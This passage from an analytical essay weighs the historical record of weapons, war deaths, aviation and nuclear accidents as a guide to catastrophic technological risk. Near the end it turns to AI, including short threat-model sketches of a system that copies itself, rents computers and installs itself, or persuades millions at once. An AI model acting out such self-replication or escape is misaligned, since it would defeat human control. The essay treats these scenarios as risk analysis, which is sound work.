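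| Period | Square metres per soldier | Lethality per square metre |
|---|---|---|
| Antiquity | 10 | 2.00 |
| Napoleonic Wars | 200 | 0.27 |
| American Civil War | 258 | 0.55 |
| First World War | 2,475 | 0.94 |
| Second World War | 27,500 | 0.47 |
| Arab-Israeli War of 1973 | 35,000 | 0.47 |

An army in 1973 had 825 times the total lethality of an ancient one, but it was spread over 3,500 times the area. Lawrence, who directs the institute that continues Dupuy's work, adds in *Dispersion versus Lethality* that soldiers fight from further away and make more use of cover. He thinks these changes together have outweighed the growth in firepower.

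Protection sometimes lagged behind destructive power. In the mid-nineteenth century, a new pointed bullet raised the effective range of an infantryman's rifle from under 200 metres to over 1,000. Daily casualty rates doubled in the wars between 1861 and 1871. Commanders learned through heavy losses that charging well-prepared infantry had become suicidal.

Lower daily losses also did not make every later war safer for soldiers. American troops in France in 1918 suffered casualties at a yearly rate of 53 per cent of their combat strength, compared with 24 per cent in the Civil War. Their loss rate on a day of combat was less than a third of the Civil War rate, but they fought day after day, whereas Civil War armies often rested for weeks between battles.

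Dispersal has a limit too. If all eight billion people spread evenly across Earth's land, including Antarctica, each would have about 18,000 square metres, roughly half of what a soldier had in 1973. Dispersal also can't protect people from harm that reaches everywhere, such as the loss of the ozone layer or several years of failed harvests.

### Has war itself become less deadly?

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Steven Pinker argued that many kinds of violence have declined. His case about war rests mainly on the period since 1945, when the United States and the Soviet Union avoided fighting each other directly and battle deaths fell relative to the world's population. His statistical critics generally accept that battle deaths fell, but they doubt that the danger of a very large war also fell.

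Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, compiled data on 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years. Those that killed at least five million people came 93 years apart on average. If such wars arrive at random at that rate, the chance of going sixty years without one is e^(−60/93), or about 52 per cent, so a gap that long is unremarkable. Cirillo and Taleb concluded that the data don't support saying either that the pattern of war has lastingly changed or that it hasn't.

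The result depends partly on whether war deaths are measured relative to the population at the time. When Cirillo and Taleb scaled past wars up to today's population, the average gap shrank to 35 years. The same calculation then gives a sixty-year gap a chance of about 18 per cent, which is more suggestive of a decline but still far from proof.

The deadliest conflict in their data, as a share of the world's population, is the series of wars around China's Three Kingdoms period, in the second and third centuries. It killed about 19 per cent of the world's people, compared with about 3 per cent for the Second World War. The 19 per cent figure may be badly wrong, since historians have sometimes inferred deaths from tax censuses, whose totals also fall when officials stop counting people. It also combines decades of separate fighting. But if it is even roughly right, wars fought with swords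 and bows passed the 15 per cent threshold in Bostrom's definition of civilizational devastation, which no modern war has reached.

Wars are hard to study because a few of them are enormous. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) examined 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that the sizes of the larger ones fit a power law, in which the probability of a war with *x* battle deaths is proportional to *x*^(−1.53). Under this law, wars at least ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times rarer (10^0.53). Clauset illustrates how strange this is by imagining that Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as today. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who passed them in random order would see long runs of tiny people and might conclude that giants no longer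 existed.

Clauset then tested whether the decades after 1940 were unusually peaceful. He called a war large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, which a quarter of the wars did. A large war began every 6.2 years on average between 1823 and 1939, but only every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003. He simulated many histories in which the chances of war never changed, and about 62 per cent of them contained a stretch at least as long and peaceful as the one after 1940. The post-war pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years to be good statistical evidence of a change. If nothing has changed, the chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War is about 43 per cent per century.

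The political scientist Bear Braumoeller found that small wars are as likely as ever to grow into very large ones, according to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019). He estimated that if people keep fighting fifty wars a century, there is about a 13 per cent chance that one of them will kill more than 1 per cent of the world's population in battle over the next hundred years, which would mean at least 70 million deaths. He thinks leaders can reach such a war through a series of steps that each seem reasonable, because nobody wants to stop while losing. Such a war would resemble an accident, since none of the leaders would have intended its final size.

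The best reply to these critics is that their data omit many early wars. Clauset and Braumoeller used a list that includes early wars only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, point out that it contains no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, despite the colonial conquests of that period. This makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful and can hide a later decline. Using a newer list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, they found that wars began much less often after 1950. The decline remained when they counted only wars deadlier than the median. They also cite historians who think the superpowers learned from the Korean War to limit their conflicts.

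Better medicine explains some of the fall in battle deaths, because many soldiers now survive wounds that would once have killed them. Some scholars consider this a reason to doubt that war has declined. Spagat and colleagues see better medicine as one of the causes of the decline, which seems right if the question is how much harm war actually does.

Spagat and colleagues make a good case that conventional wars have become less frequent. But the decades since 1950 are too short a period to establish how likely a war that kills tens of millions is, because such a war is expected once a century or less. Counts of battle deaths also leave out most of the harm in the largest wars. Clauset puts deaths in the Second World War at 16.6 million, while Cirillo and Taleb, who include civilians, put them at 73 million. Both lists of wars end before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which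 has killed far more soldiers than Clauset's threshold for a large war.

### Safer aircraft and workplaces

The evidence of improvement is much clearer in civil aviation, because airlines make millions of flights a year. The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and a colleague calculated that a passenger's chance of dying fell 39-fold, from about 1 in 350,000 per boarding between 1968 and 1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The number of deaths has also fallen, even though aircraft became larger over this period and a single crash could kill more people. The biggest airliner, the Airbus A380, can legally carry more than 850 passengers, but the deadliest accident is still the 1977 collision of two jumbo jets on a runway in Tenerife, which killed 583 people.

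Much of the improvement came from investigating crashes. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, a model that had been the first jet airliner in commercial service, broke up in the air within three months of each other. Investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure, as repeated flights would, until the metal cracked. They found that metal fatigue could tear open a pressurised cabin far sooner than the designers had expected, and manufacturers everywhere changed their designs.

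Work has become safer as well. American government statisticians estimated about 61 deaths per 100,000 workers in 1913, and in recent years the rate has been below 4. Some of the fall came from people moving out of mines and factories into offices, but dangerous jobs also became safer. Accidents killed 3,242 American coal miners in 1907, the worst year on record. The industry now employs far fewer people, but the death rate per miner has also fallen by more than 90%.

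These figures measure the risk per flight or per worker, which can fall even as the expected number of deaths rises. Suppose a chemical company prevents nine out of ten accidents but adopts a new process that makes each remaining accident kill ten thousand people instead of ten. The expected number of deaths rises a hundredfold, yet the company has fewer accidents and looks safer in most decades. The Bhopal disaster happened in 1984, during a long period when industrial work was becoming safer in many countries.

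### When accidents hurt outsiders

The researcher Ben Garfinkel offers a reason why unsafe technologies usually do limited damage. If the risks of flying outweighed the benefits, people would not fly. If the benefits are larger, they fly and are better off on average, even though some die. Either way, aircraft do not make the world worse through accidents that hurt only their users.

The argument can be written with *b* as the benefit of a technology to its users, *u* as the accident harm they can expect to suffer themselves, and *o* as the accident harm that other people can expect. Well-informed, self-interested users adopt the technology when *b* is greater than *u*. The technology makes the world worse when *b* is less than *u* + *o*. Both can be true only if *o* is greater than *b* − *u*, so the harm to outsiders must exceed the users' net gain. Harm to outsiders is an externality, so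 Garfinkel concludes that any scenario in which accidents make the world much worse must involve externalities.

He also expects such externalities to shrink over time, because people are less willing to use unsafe technology and everyone has some reason to help engineers fix it. He therefore tends to worry more about technologies that harm outsiders when they work as intended.

The accidents that have reached the whole world fit the first part of this argument well. The owner of a refrigerator got cold food and bore only a tiny share of the damage to the ozone layer. The people who probably released the 1977 influenza virus bore only a tiny share of the illness it caused. But users can avoid a danger only if they know about it, and at first nobody knew what CFCs did to ozone. Users can also harm themselves for decades without noticing. Drivers kept buying leaded petrol even though they and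 their children breathed in the lead.

The people who run any one technology are a small part of humanity, so almost all the harm from a planetary accident would fall on others. If an experiment had a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone, each scientist's own risk of dying from it would be well below the average person's yearly risk of dying on the road. Self-preservation would be unlikely to stop the work, even though the expected loss is 80,000 lives. Garfinkel's argument is therefore a good reason to expect ordinary accidents to stay tolerable, but a much weaker reason to expect the same of the largest ones.

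Garfinkel himself makes an exception for weapons of mass destruction. A country may value them so highly for preventing invasion that it accepts unusual risks to itself. They are built to kill many people quickly, so a mistake with them can do the same. They are also hard to make safer, because keeping them ready for immediate use makes a mistaken launch easier. He finds a very damaging AI accident easiest to imagine if the AI system resembles such a weapon, and much harder if the systems have ordinary uses and spread gradually. Even for nuclear weapons, he doubts that the chance of accidental catastrophe in any one year is very high.

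### Sharing a danger to gain an advantage

Rivalry can make people accept dangers they would otherwise avoid. In the 1960s the US Air Force kept several bombers carrying hydrogen bombs in the air at all times, so that a surprise Soviet attack could not destroy the whole fleet on the ground. Commanders knew that aircraft sometimes crash, but they accepted that risk to make the threat of retaliation more reliable.

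In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, dismissed the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation as a "negligible factor", according to documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Three years later a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell to the ground. A government weapons laboratory later concluded that a single switch in the "safe" position had prevented a major catastrophe, according to other records from the archive. In 1966 a bomber collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain, and the conventional explosives in two of its bombs scattered plutonium over farmland.

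After that crash, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed ending the flights, but the military objected and he settled for fewer. On 21 January 1968, another bomber, carrying four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed near the American air base at Thule in Greenland, contaminating the surrounding ice with plutonium. The United States ended airborne alert the next day, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*.

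Outsiders bore part of the risk and had little say in it. Denmark, which ruled Greenland, publicly banned nuclear weapons from its territory, although its prime minister had privately signalled in 1957 that he would not object to them. The Danish government could not build a safer substitute for American bombers, and Greenlanders had even less influence.

The episode also gives Garfinkel some support. No bomb produced a nuclear explosion, and the accidents embarrassed the government responsible, which replaced the flights with missiles and submarines that did the same job with less risk of a crash. But this came about seven years after Goldsboro, following two further serious accidents. The alert flights were also only part of the problem. Blair (2014), reviewing Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, cites a government document that lists at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons involved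 in incidents between 1950 and 1968.

Former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig makes the general argument in *Technology Roulette* (2018), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He accepts that the American military has good reasons to seek better technology than its rivals, but he expects complex, opaque and new systems to produce accidents. Superiority does not prevent them, he argues, because deterrence is "a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents".

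Superiority may even make accidents more likely. Rivals usually copy a new technology soon after its invention, and they may spend less on safety. A pathogen or an AI system that one country releases by mistake can then harm the others. Danzig doubts that keeping people "in the loop" of automated operations will help much, and thinks nobody can reliably estimate the risks. He recommends that the United States design systems to fail less badly, plan for accidents as seriously as for attacks, and help its opponents keep control of their own technology. The last recommendation is the hardest to follow, because the United States would have to make its rivals' weapons safer while trying to stay ahead of them.

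### Can organisations run dangerous systems safely?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. He called a system complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that operators do not expect and cannot easily see, and tightly coupled if one step quickly leads to the next, with little time to stop and think. In a system with both properties, small faults can combine into a failure that nobody planned for and that spreads before anyone understands it.

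His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve that should have closed stuck open and let cooling water escape. The valve appeared shut to the operators because a light in the control room showed only that the signal to close had been sent. They thought the reactor had too much water and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Each fault was minor, and the operators' decision made sense given what they could see.

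Perrow did not think more safety devices would solve the problem, since each one adds parts that can interact. He also thought that tightly coupled systems need strict central control, while complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, and that an organisation cannot fully provide both. He recommended abandoning nuclear weapons and nuclear power, but thought aviation could be made safer and was worth keeping.

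A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, was more optimistic. They studied organisations that ran hazardous systems with very few serious accidents, such as air traffic control centres and American aircraft carriers. On a carrier, crews launch and land jets within minutes of one another on a short, crowded deck, often with fuel and weapons nearby. The researchers attributed the good record to constant training, overlapping checks, leaders who put safety first, and a willingness to let junior people act, so that even a low-ranking sailor who sees a danger can stop a landing.

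These studies show that complex, hurried work can be very safe, but the researchers picked organisations that already had good records. Carrier crews also practise the same operations thousands of times and quickly see the results of their mistakes, whereas nobody gets that kind of practice at handling a nuclear crisis.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). There had been no accidental nuclear war or nuclear detonation, which at first sight favoured the optimists, but Sagan found many near misses in the archives. A number of them looked like the accidents Perrow had described.

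One false alarm happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm, which also sounded at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong alarm rang, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway and signalled them to stop.

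Sagan also showed how a safety measure could create a new danger. The bomber that crashed near Thule in 1968 was there to monitor an American early-warning radar, so that commanders could tell a broken communications line from an attack. If it had hit the radar station and one of its bombs had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at once. They might well have taken this for the start of a Soviet attack.

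Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. Near misses alone cannot settle the matter, because each contains both a failure and a recovery. An optimist could point out that the officer at Volk Field did stop the fighters, which is what overlapping checks are for. But Sagan also found that after such incidents, military organisations often blamed individuals, kept the incidents secret or reported them in a favourable light, so other units did not learn from them. This is stronger evidence against the optimists, because high reliability depends on honest learning, which the people who run dangerous systems have reasons to avoid.

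### What learning from accidents requires

Airlines, factories and armies became safer partly by studying failures they had survived. The two Comet crashes killed 56 people, but engineers could examine the wreckage and redesign the aircraft, and there were many years of flying ahead in which to apply the lesson. The armies that faced the new rifle bullet in the 1860s lost huge numbers of men, but armies still existed afterwards and could change their tactics.

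Max Tegmark worries about technologies whose first serious failure would leave no chance to learn from it. With such technologies, people can learn enough from smaller failures and near misses only if these have causes similar to those of a serious failure and the people involved report them honestly. After the crashes in Spain and Greenland, American designers made nuclear bombs safer by developing conventional explosives that fire or impact is much less likely to set off. People could also have learned a great deal about warning systems from a nuclear war that began with a false alarm, but the war might have left nobody able to build better ones.

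## How much can be inferred from the record so far?

The history of technology gives some reason to expect more destructive inventions, but it isn't enough to estimate how likely a planet-wide accident is. It supports two opposite inductions, both weaker than they sound. Since the most destructive thing people know how to do has kept getting worse, it may get worse again. But people have also come through every invention so far without devastation, so perhaps they always will.

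### A maximum that cannot fall

The greatest destructive reach so far cannot fall as long as people remember how to build their worst weapon, whatever they invent later. It is a running maximum, like a town's record for its wettest day, which can only stand or rise even if the climate is getting no wetter. The fact that the maximum has never fallen is therefore no evidence of a trend.

An unchanging process also sets new records, at a rate that is easy to calculate. Suppose the reach of each new technology is an independent draw from the same distribution. Each of the first *n* draws is equally likely to be the largest, so the *n*th has a 1/*n* chance of setting a record. The first draw is a record automatically, the second has a chance of 1/2 and the third 1/3. The average number of records in *n* draws is

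1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*

A hundred draws produce about 5.2 records on average. The expected number in *n* draws grows very slowly, roughly as the natural logarithm of *n* plus 0.577, according to *Extremes and Records* (2019), so a thousand draws produce only about 7.5. The *n*th draw sets a record with probability 1/*n*, a rule that *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series* (2017) calls universal because it holds whatever the shape of the distribution. After a hundred draws, the next one therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of setting a record.

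Real weapons seem to set records much more often than chance would predict. Of the eleven weapons scored earlier on Trevor Dupuy's lethality index, eight set a new record when they appeared. Eleven independent draws would give three records on average, and the chance of eight or more is about 1 in 2,000. But historians write about the weapons that mattered and leave out thousands of other designs. If the eleven are the most notable of a thousand, eight records is about what chance would produce.

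Huge jumps between records are also inconclusive. If most inventions are nearly harmless and a very few are enormously destructive, each record can far exceed the last even if the distribution never changes.

A real trend would be a change in the distribution itself. *Records in a changing world* (Joachim Krug, 2007) examines this case. If typical reach rose steadily with each invention, the chance of a record would level off instead of shrinking towards zero. The evidence for a trend would be stronger still if ordinary technologies, and not just the worst ones, had become more destructive. This has happened with weapons. The US Army rifle of 1903 scores nearly seventeen times as high as an eighteenth-century flintlock, and both were ordinary weapons, far less lethal than the artillery of their day. But armies want deadlier weapons, so this is poor evidence about technology in general.

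Records for destructiveness can also cluster in recent centuries because people invent more. If the number of inventions doubles every generation, the latest generation has produced about half of all inventions ever made. It therefore has about an even chance of having produced the most destructive one, even if each new invention is no more likely to be highly destructive than earlier ones. This is little comfort about the next fifty years, because more inventions would still bring more records.

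### Inventions that build on one another

New technologies build on earlier ones, so they are not independent samples. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to ignite its fuel, and a fission bomb uses ordinary explosives to force its plutonium or uranium together.

The simplest model of a series with memory is a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step, equally likely to be up or down. Right after a record, the next step sets another with probability 1/2, according to *Records in Fractal Stochastic Processes* (2017). A walk of a hundred steps has about eleven records on average, twice as many as a hundred independent draws, even though it has no upward tendency. A surplus of records therefore doesn't prove a trend, but it does mean that 1/(*n* + 1) is much too low an estimate of the chance of another record in a field where somebody has just made a breakthrough.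 Between 1945 and 1961, for example, bomb designers broke the record for yield several times.

Engineers can also do better than a random walk, because they can discard a bad design and return to the best one. This is a better reason to expect growth than any count of records, since it explains why growth happens. It also explains why growth can stop when nobody wants more, as with bomb yields after 1961.

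### Surviving every invention so far

The classic formula for the opposite induction is the rule of succession. It comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace, a French mathematician of the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, who asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. The rule assumes that an event has a fixed but unknown chance of happening in each trial, and that all values of this chance are equally likely beforehand. Under the rule, after *n* trials without the event, its chance in the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2).

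Suppose that each trial is an invention and the event is the devastation of civilization. After 1,000 inventions without devastation, the chance that the next one brings it is 1/1,002, or about 0.1 per cent. The chance of getting safely through another 1,000 is

(1001/1002) × (1002/1003) × … × (2000/2001) = 1001/2001

because all the numbers in between cancel. So the chance of at least one devastating invention in the next 1,000 is about half. This is lower than the 63 per cent for a fixed chance of one in a thousand, because each harmless invention reduces the estimate for the one after it.

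The weakness of Laplace's rule is its assumption about what people believed beforehand. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession*, an online essay, points out that the rule gives any event a 50 per cent chance in the first trial. In 1950, the first year after two countries had nuclear weapons, the rule would have put the chance of nuclear war at one half. The essay proposes replacing 1/(*n* + 2) with 1/(*n* + *M* + 2), where a larger *M* means a lower starting chance.

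If Bostrom's urn of inventions is large, Laplace's rule also gives almost no weight to the possibility that it contains no black balls, meaning no inventions that can devastate civilization. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) describes a result that C. D. Broad published in 1918. If every mix of black and white balls is equally likely beforehand, the chance for the next ball is the same as in Laplace's rule, whatever the size of the urn. Under the same assumption, after 1,000 white draws from an urn of a million balls, the chance that all the rest are white is only about 0.1 per cent. Anyone who considers an urn without black balls a realistic possibility has to give it some weight from the start.

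The table gives the conclusions that people with different starting views should draw from the same 1,000 harmless inventions.

| Starting view | Chance that the next invention is devastating | Chance that at least one of the next 1,000 is |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, 1 in 2 for the first invention | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 for the first invention | 0.009% | 8% |
| 1 in a million for the first invention | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
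| Even odds that no invention can be devastating, and Laplace's rule otherwise | 0.0001% | 0.05% |

One person ends up at even odds and another at 1 in 2,000. Someone who began at one in a million learns almost nothing from the record, because 1,000 inventions are too few to test so small a chance. The record does rule out high probabilities. If each invention had a 1 per cent chance of devastating civilization, the chance of getting through 1,000 of them would be only about 1 in 23,000.

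### What counts as one invention?

The answer also depends on how one counts draws from Bostrom's urn. *A toy model for technological existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies Laplace's rule to the urn, with a black ball meaning human extinction. If each of the past 10,000 years counts as one draw, the chance of a black ball in the next century is 1 per cent. If only the past 250 years count, it is 28 per cent. Counting each year of each person's life since 1750 as a draw gives 62 per cent, and counting each billion dollars of world output gives 90 per cent. The post warns against taking the model too literally.

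Sevilla and Erdil (2022) solve part of this problem in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. They imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 67 per cent chance of another quiet decade, while the other treats it as ten one-year trials and gets 52 per cent. Sevilla and Erdil recommend a formula that gives the same answer however the time is divided. If an event has not happened in a period *T*, the chance that it will not happen in a further period *t* is 1/(1 + *t*/*T*).

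With this formula, measuring history in years or days gives the same answer, but measuring it in dollars still gives a different one, because the economy has grown so unevenly. The answer depends on the ratio *t*/*T*, the amount of inventing still to come in the period compared with all the inventing so far. The forum post's four answers differ because this ratio differs. A person who expects the next century to bring ten times as much invention as all of history should be much less reassured by the record so far than one who expects a tenth as much.

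The formula has the same form as a result about records. After *n* independent draws, the chance that none of the next *m* sets a record is *n*/(*n* + *m*), which is 1/(1 + *m*/*n*). In effect, Laplace's rule treats devastation as no less likely than a new record for destructive reach. A devastating invention would set such a record, but most new records might fall far short of devastation. Laplace's answer is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a best guess if the distribution stays the same. If inventions are becoming more destructive, it can no longer be relied on as an upper limit.

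It also isn't clear how many existing inventions are harmless. CFCs seemed harmless for more than forty years. Nuclear weapons have not devastated civilization, but they still could, so it is too early to count them as harmless.

### Can survivors trust their own history?

Only survivors can examine the record, so nobody could count an invention that had killed everyone. This bias is an observation selection effect. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, tried to measure it for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions. The "shadow" is the set of histories that nobody would have survived to observe.

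In their simplest model, a catastrophe has a probability *P* of happening in some past period, and people have a probability *Q* of surviving it. They take *P* as 0.5 and *Q* as 0.1. On a thousand planets like this, about 500 would suffer the catastrophe and 50 of those would still have observers. Adding the 500 planets that escaped makes 550 with observers, and only one in eleven of these has a catastrophe in its past. The true chance is one in two, or 5.5 times as high. In general the true chance is higher by a factor of

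(1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q*

which grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in estimates from history for events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this leaves out half of the evidence. Long survival is itself a sign that the danger is low, and he argues that the two effects cancel out.

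In a larger example, suppose there are 100,000 quiet planets, where the chance of an eruption in each age is one in eleven, and 100,000 violent ones, where it is one in two. On either kind, people have a one in ten chance of surviving each eruption. After eleven ages, about 39,000 quiet planets still have observers, but only about 140 violent ones do. Observers who find exactly one eruption in their past live on about 3,855 quiet planets and 54 violent ones, so they should be confident that their planet is quiet and that the frequency they see, once in eleven ages, is the true one. The factor of 5.5 is correct for the survivors on violent planets, but there are hardly any of them.

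Thomas makes the same point with two characters. Jack lives on Earth, and Jill lives on Mars, where eruptions on Earth cannot hurt her. Only Jill could have seen Earth's people die out. But both know the same history, and Thomas thinks they should estimate the same risk from it, regardless of what else each could have observed.

The debate is not quite over, because Thomas accepts that his argument relies on a disputed view about when people should match their beliefs to known chances. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, another online essay, allows that the bias can appear under extra assumptions, such as a very large number of inhabited planets. If every planet in a vast universe faced the same unknown danger, somebody would survive even if the danger were high, so it is harder to say what the survivors should infer. Still, Thomas seems right that long survival is ordinarily good evidence of safety.

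The dispute matters less for planetary accidents than it first appears. Ćirković and colleagues say that people can learn little from deep history about most man-made dangers. The effect is also weak unless a disaster kills nearly everyone. A disaster that just met Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation would leave 85 per cent of the world's people alive to remember it. If *Q* is the share who survive, the formula gives a factor of at most 1.18. People would know if a technology had already devastated the modern world, so the fact that none has is real evidence.

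### One or two relevant cases

There may be too little history to learn from. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that, apart from asteroid and comet impacts, humanity had probably faced no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century. He counted the first atomic test as the first man-made one. On this view, nuclear weapons and perhaps engineered pathogens are the only technologies so far that could have threatened humanity as a whole, and one or two cases are too few to generalize from. Counting the electric generator as dangerous because it eventually led to AI would not properly enlarge the sample, since it assumes that AI is dangerous, which is the question at issue.

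The list is short and covers a short period. Thomas discusses an estimate of natural extinction risk based on the roughly 200,000 years that our species has survived. Surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the risk is 1 in 100 million a year than if it is 7 in 100,000. The 81 years since 1945 rule out far less. Even with a 3.7 per cent chance of extinction every year, about one civilization in twenty would last that long.

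The best reply is that the argument extrapolates the growth of power, not of extinction risk. An engineer can see the danger of a flood from repeated measurements of a river rising towards the top of a levee, even if it has never flooded there. Similarly, the energy of explosives and the range of weapons increased long before anyone could threaten the whole world.

This answers the complaint that nothing before 1945 is relevant, but the sample is still small. A river usually rises smoothly, while most of the growth in explosive power came from one discovery, nuclear energy, so dozens of measurements of bombs built on that discovery don't count as independent cases. The levee comparison also assumes that damage follows once the water is high enough. A technology with great destructive reach does damage only if something goes wrong, and a record of growing power doesn't show how often that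 will happen.

### Looking for danger on purpose

Both inductions treat inventions as random draws, but inventors choose where to look. Nielsen illustrates the difference with ice-nine, a form of ice in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that stays solid at room temperature and freezes any water it touches. People often argue that such a substance cannot be easy to make, because in billions of years it would have formed by chance and frozen the oceans. Nielsen finds this reasonable up to a point, but his objection to natural records also applies here, since only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements have arisen by chance.

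DNA shows how small such a fraction can be. A stretch of 100 DNA letters has about 10^60 (4^100) possible sequences. If 10^30 microbes had each tried a new one every second for four billion years, they would have covered about one in ten trillion of them. A biologist who knows what a sequence does can ignore nearly all the rest. A safe history of accidental discoveries is therefore weak evidence about the safety of deliberate research guided by good theory. The chance of drawing a black ball can also rise as understanding improves, which Laplace's rule does not allow for.

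Directed search is also reassuring in some ways. Most researchers are looking for something useful, such as vaccines or safer explosives, and they avoid some dangers once they understand them. Much of the past century's invention was also deliberate, including decades of well-funded work on weapons, so the recent record is more informative than billions of years of random chemistry. Nielsen does not claim that easy ways to destroy the world are likely to exist. He doubts that anyone could test the question in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies, including ones nobody has imagined.

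### How much weight the induction can bear

The growth of destructive reach is a good reason not to assume that the most destructive technology today is the most destructive one possible. That assumption would have been wrong several times in the past two centuries, and people now invent faster and with better theories. But the record does not show that the next very powerful technology will be more destructive than any before it, and it contains almost no information about accidents on that scale.

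The record so far is enough to support taking precautions. Even the table's lowest chance for the next 1,000 inventions, 0.05 per cent, would mean an expected loss of 600,000 lives at Bostrom's threshold. A sceptic could start from a still lower probability without contradicting the record. But the record also can't justify an estimate like Ord's one in six. Such an estimate has to come from knowledge of the particular technology, including how it fails and what could stop a failure from spreading.

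## Is AI similar enough to earlier technologies for the comparison to hold?

Earlier technologies are a fair guide to how quickly AI will spread through the economy, but a poor one to how large its worst accident could be. Like electricity, AI changes little until people build products around it and reorganise their work. In the past, that has usually taken decades. But an AI system can act on its own and run as a million identical copies, and a faulty one may do harm long before most organisations have learned to use AI.

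### Five kinds of precedent

People have compared AI to at least five kinds of thing, and each comparison leads to different expectations.

| AI compared to | Expected reach | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon | Very large, because its makers want it to be | Rare, but one could set off much of an arsenal |
| A general-purpose technology, such as electricity | Large over decades, small in any one event | Frequent and mostly local, and fewer as people learn |
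| Ordinary software | As wide as the number of machines that run it | The same fault appears everywhere at once, but engineers can usually repair it |
| A self-replicating agent, such as a virus | Global, however small the first release | One escape may be enough |
| A more capable species | Everything that people now control | People suffer the side effects of aims they cannot override |

The comparison with weapons fits military AI, but companies build most AI systems to write software, answer questions and do office work. Electricity is a better comparison for how people use AI, but an AI system, unlike a generator, may be able to copy itself or plan its next step.

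The species comparison is the most alarming and has the fewest cases behind it. Humans have wiped out many other species, mostly as a side effect of hunting and farming, and might fare no better alongside machines far more capable than they are. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026) opened with the question of whether AI is an "alien mind" to which past technologies are no guide. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, replies that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines and that many key innovations are still missing. That objection concerns machines that far exceed people, so it matters less for a planetary accident, which might need only very many copies of a system about as capable as a skilled person.

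AI doesn't have to fit a single row of the table. A system that writes advertisements has little in common with a virus, but it would have a good deal in common with one if it could rent computers and install itself on them. The important features for accidents are how harm would spread from one failure and whether anyone could stop it, and both depend on how people set the system up.

### Can something that releases no energy have great reach?

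A trained AI model is a long list of numbers. It can't burn or poison anybody, and it affects the world only when people or machines act on its output. AI has no destructive reach if the term means explosive power.

But a control system can do as much harm as whatever it controls. The cheap computer chip that caused false warnings of nuclear attack in 1980 released almost no energy, but it was dangerous because commanders could have launched missiles in response to the warnings.

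Bad information can also kill on a huge scale without weapons. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and the government took grain from the villages based on these reports. The false figures were only one cause of the famine that followed, which killed tens of millions of people. According to *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)* (Sahay, 2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell sees AI as a "social technology" that, like a market or a bureaucracy, gives a simplified picture of a complex society. A government that relied on AI for that picture could make the same kind of mistake.

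Persuasion is a third route. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They point out that in one set of experiments the most anyone stood to lose was a £20 bonus. That is a fair criticism of the experiments, but a system could be dangerous without being more persuasive than people, because it could try an ordinary confidence trick on a million of them at once. It also often wouldn't need to persuade people to give it access to their accounts, since most who do so find the system useful.

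An AI system's reach is limited to what it can access and what it helps people invent. Narayanan finds this reassuring. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025), he says that power belongs both to the AI system and to the environment in which people deploy it, and "that environment is something that we control". This is true of the decision to connect an AI system to a power grid, but less clearly true of the internet, which nobody controls as a whole.

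### The case for AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the fullest version of the electricity comparison in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. A normal technology can still be important, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

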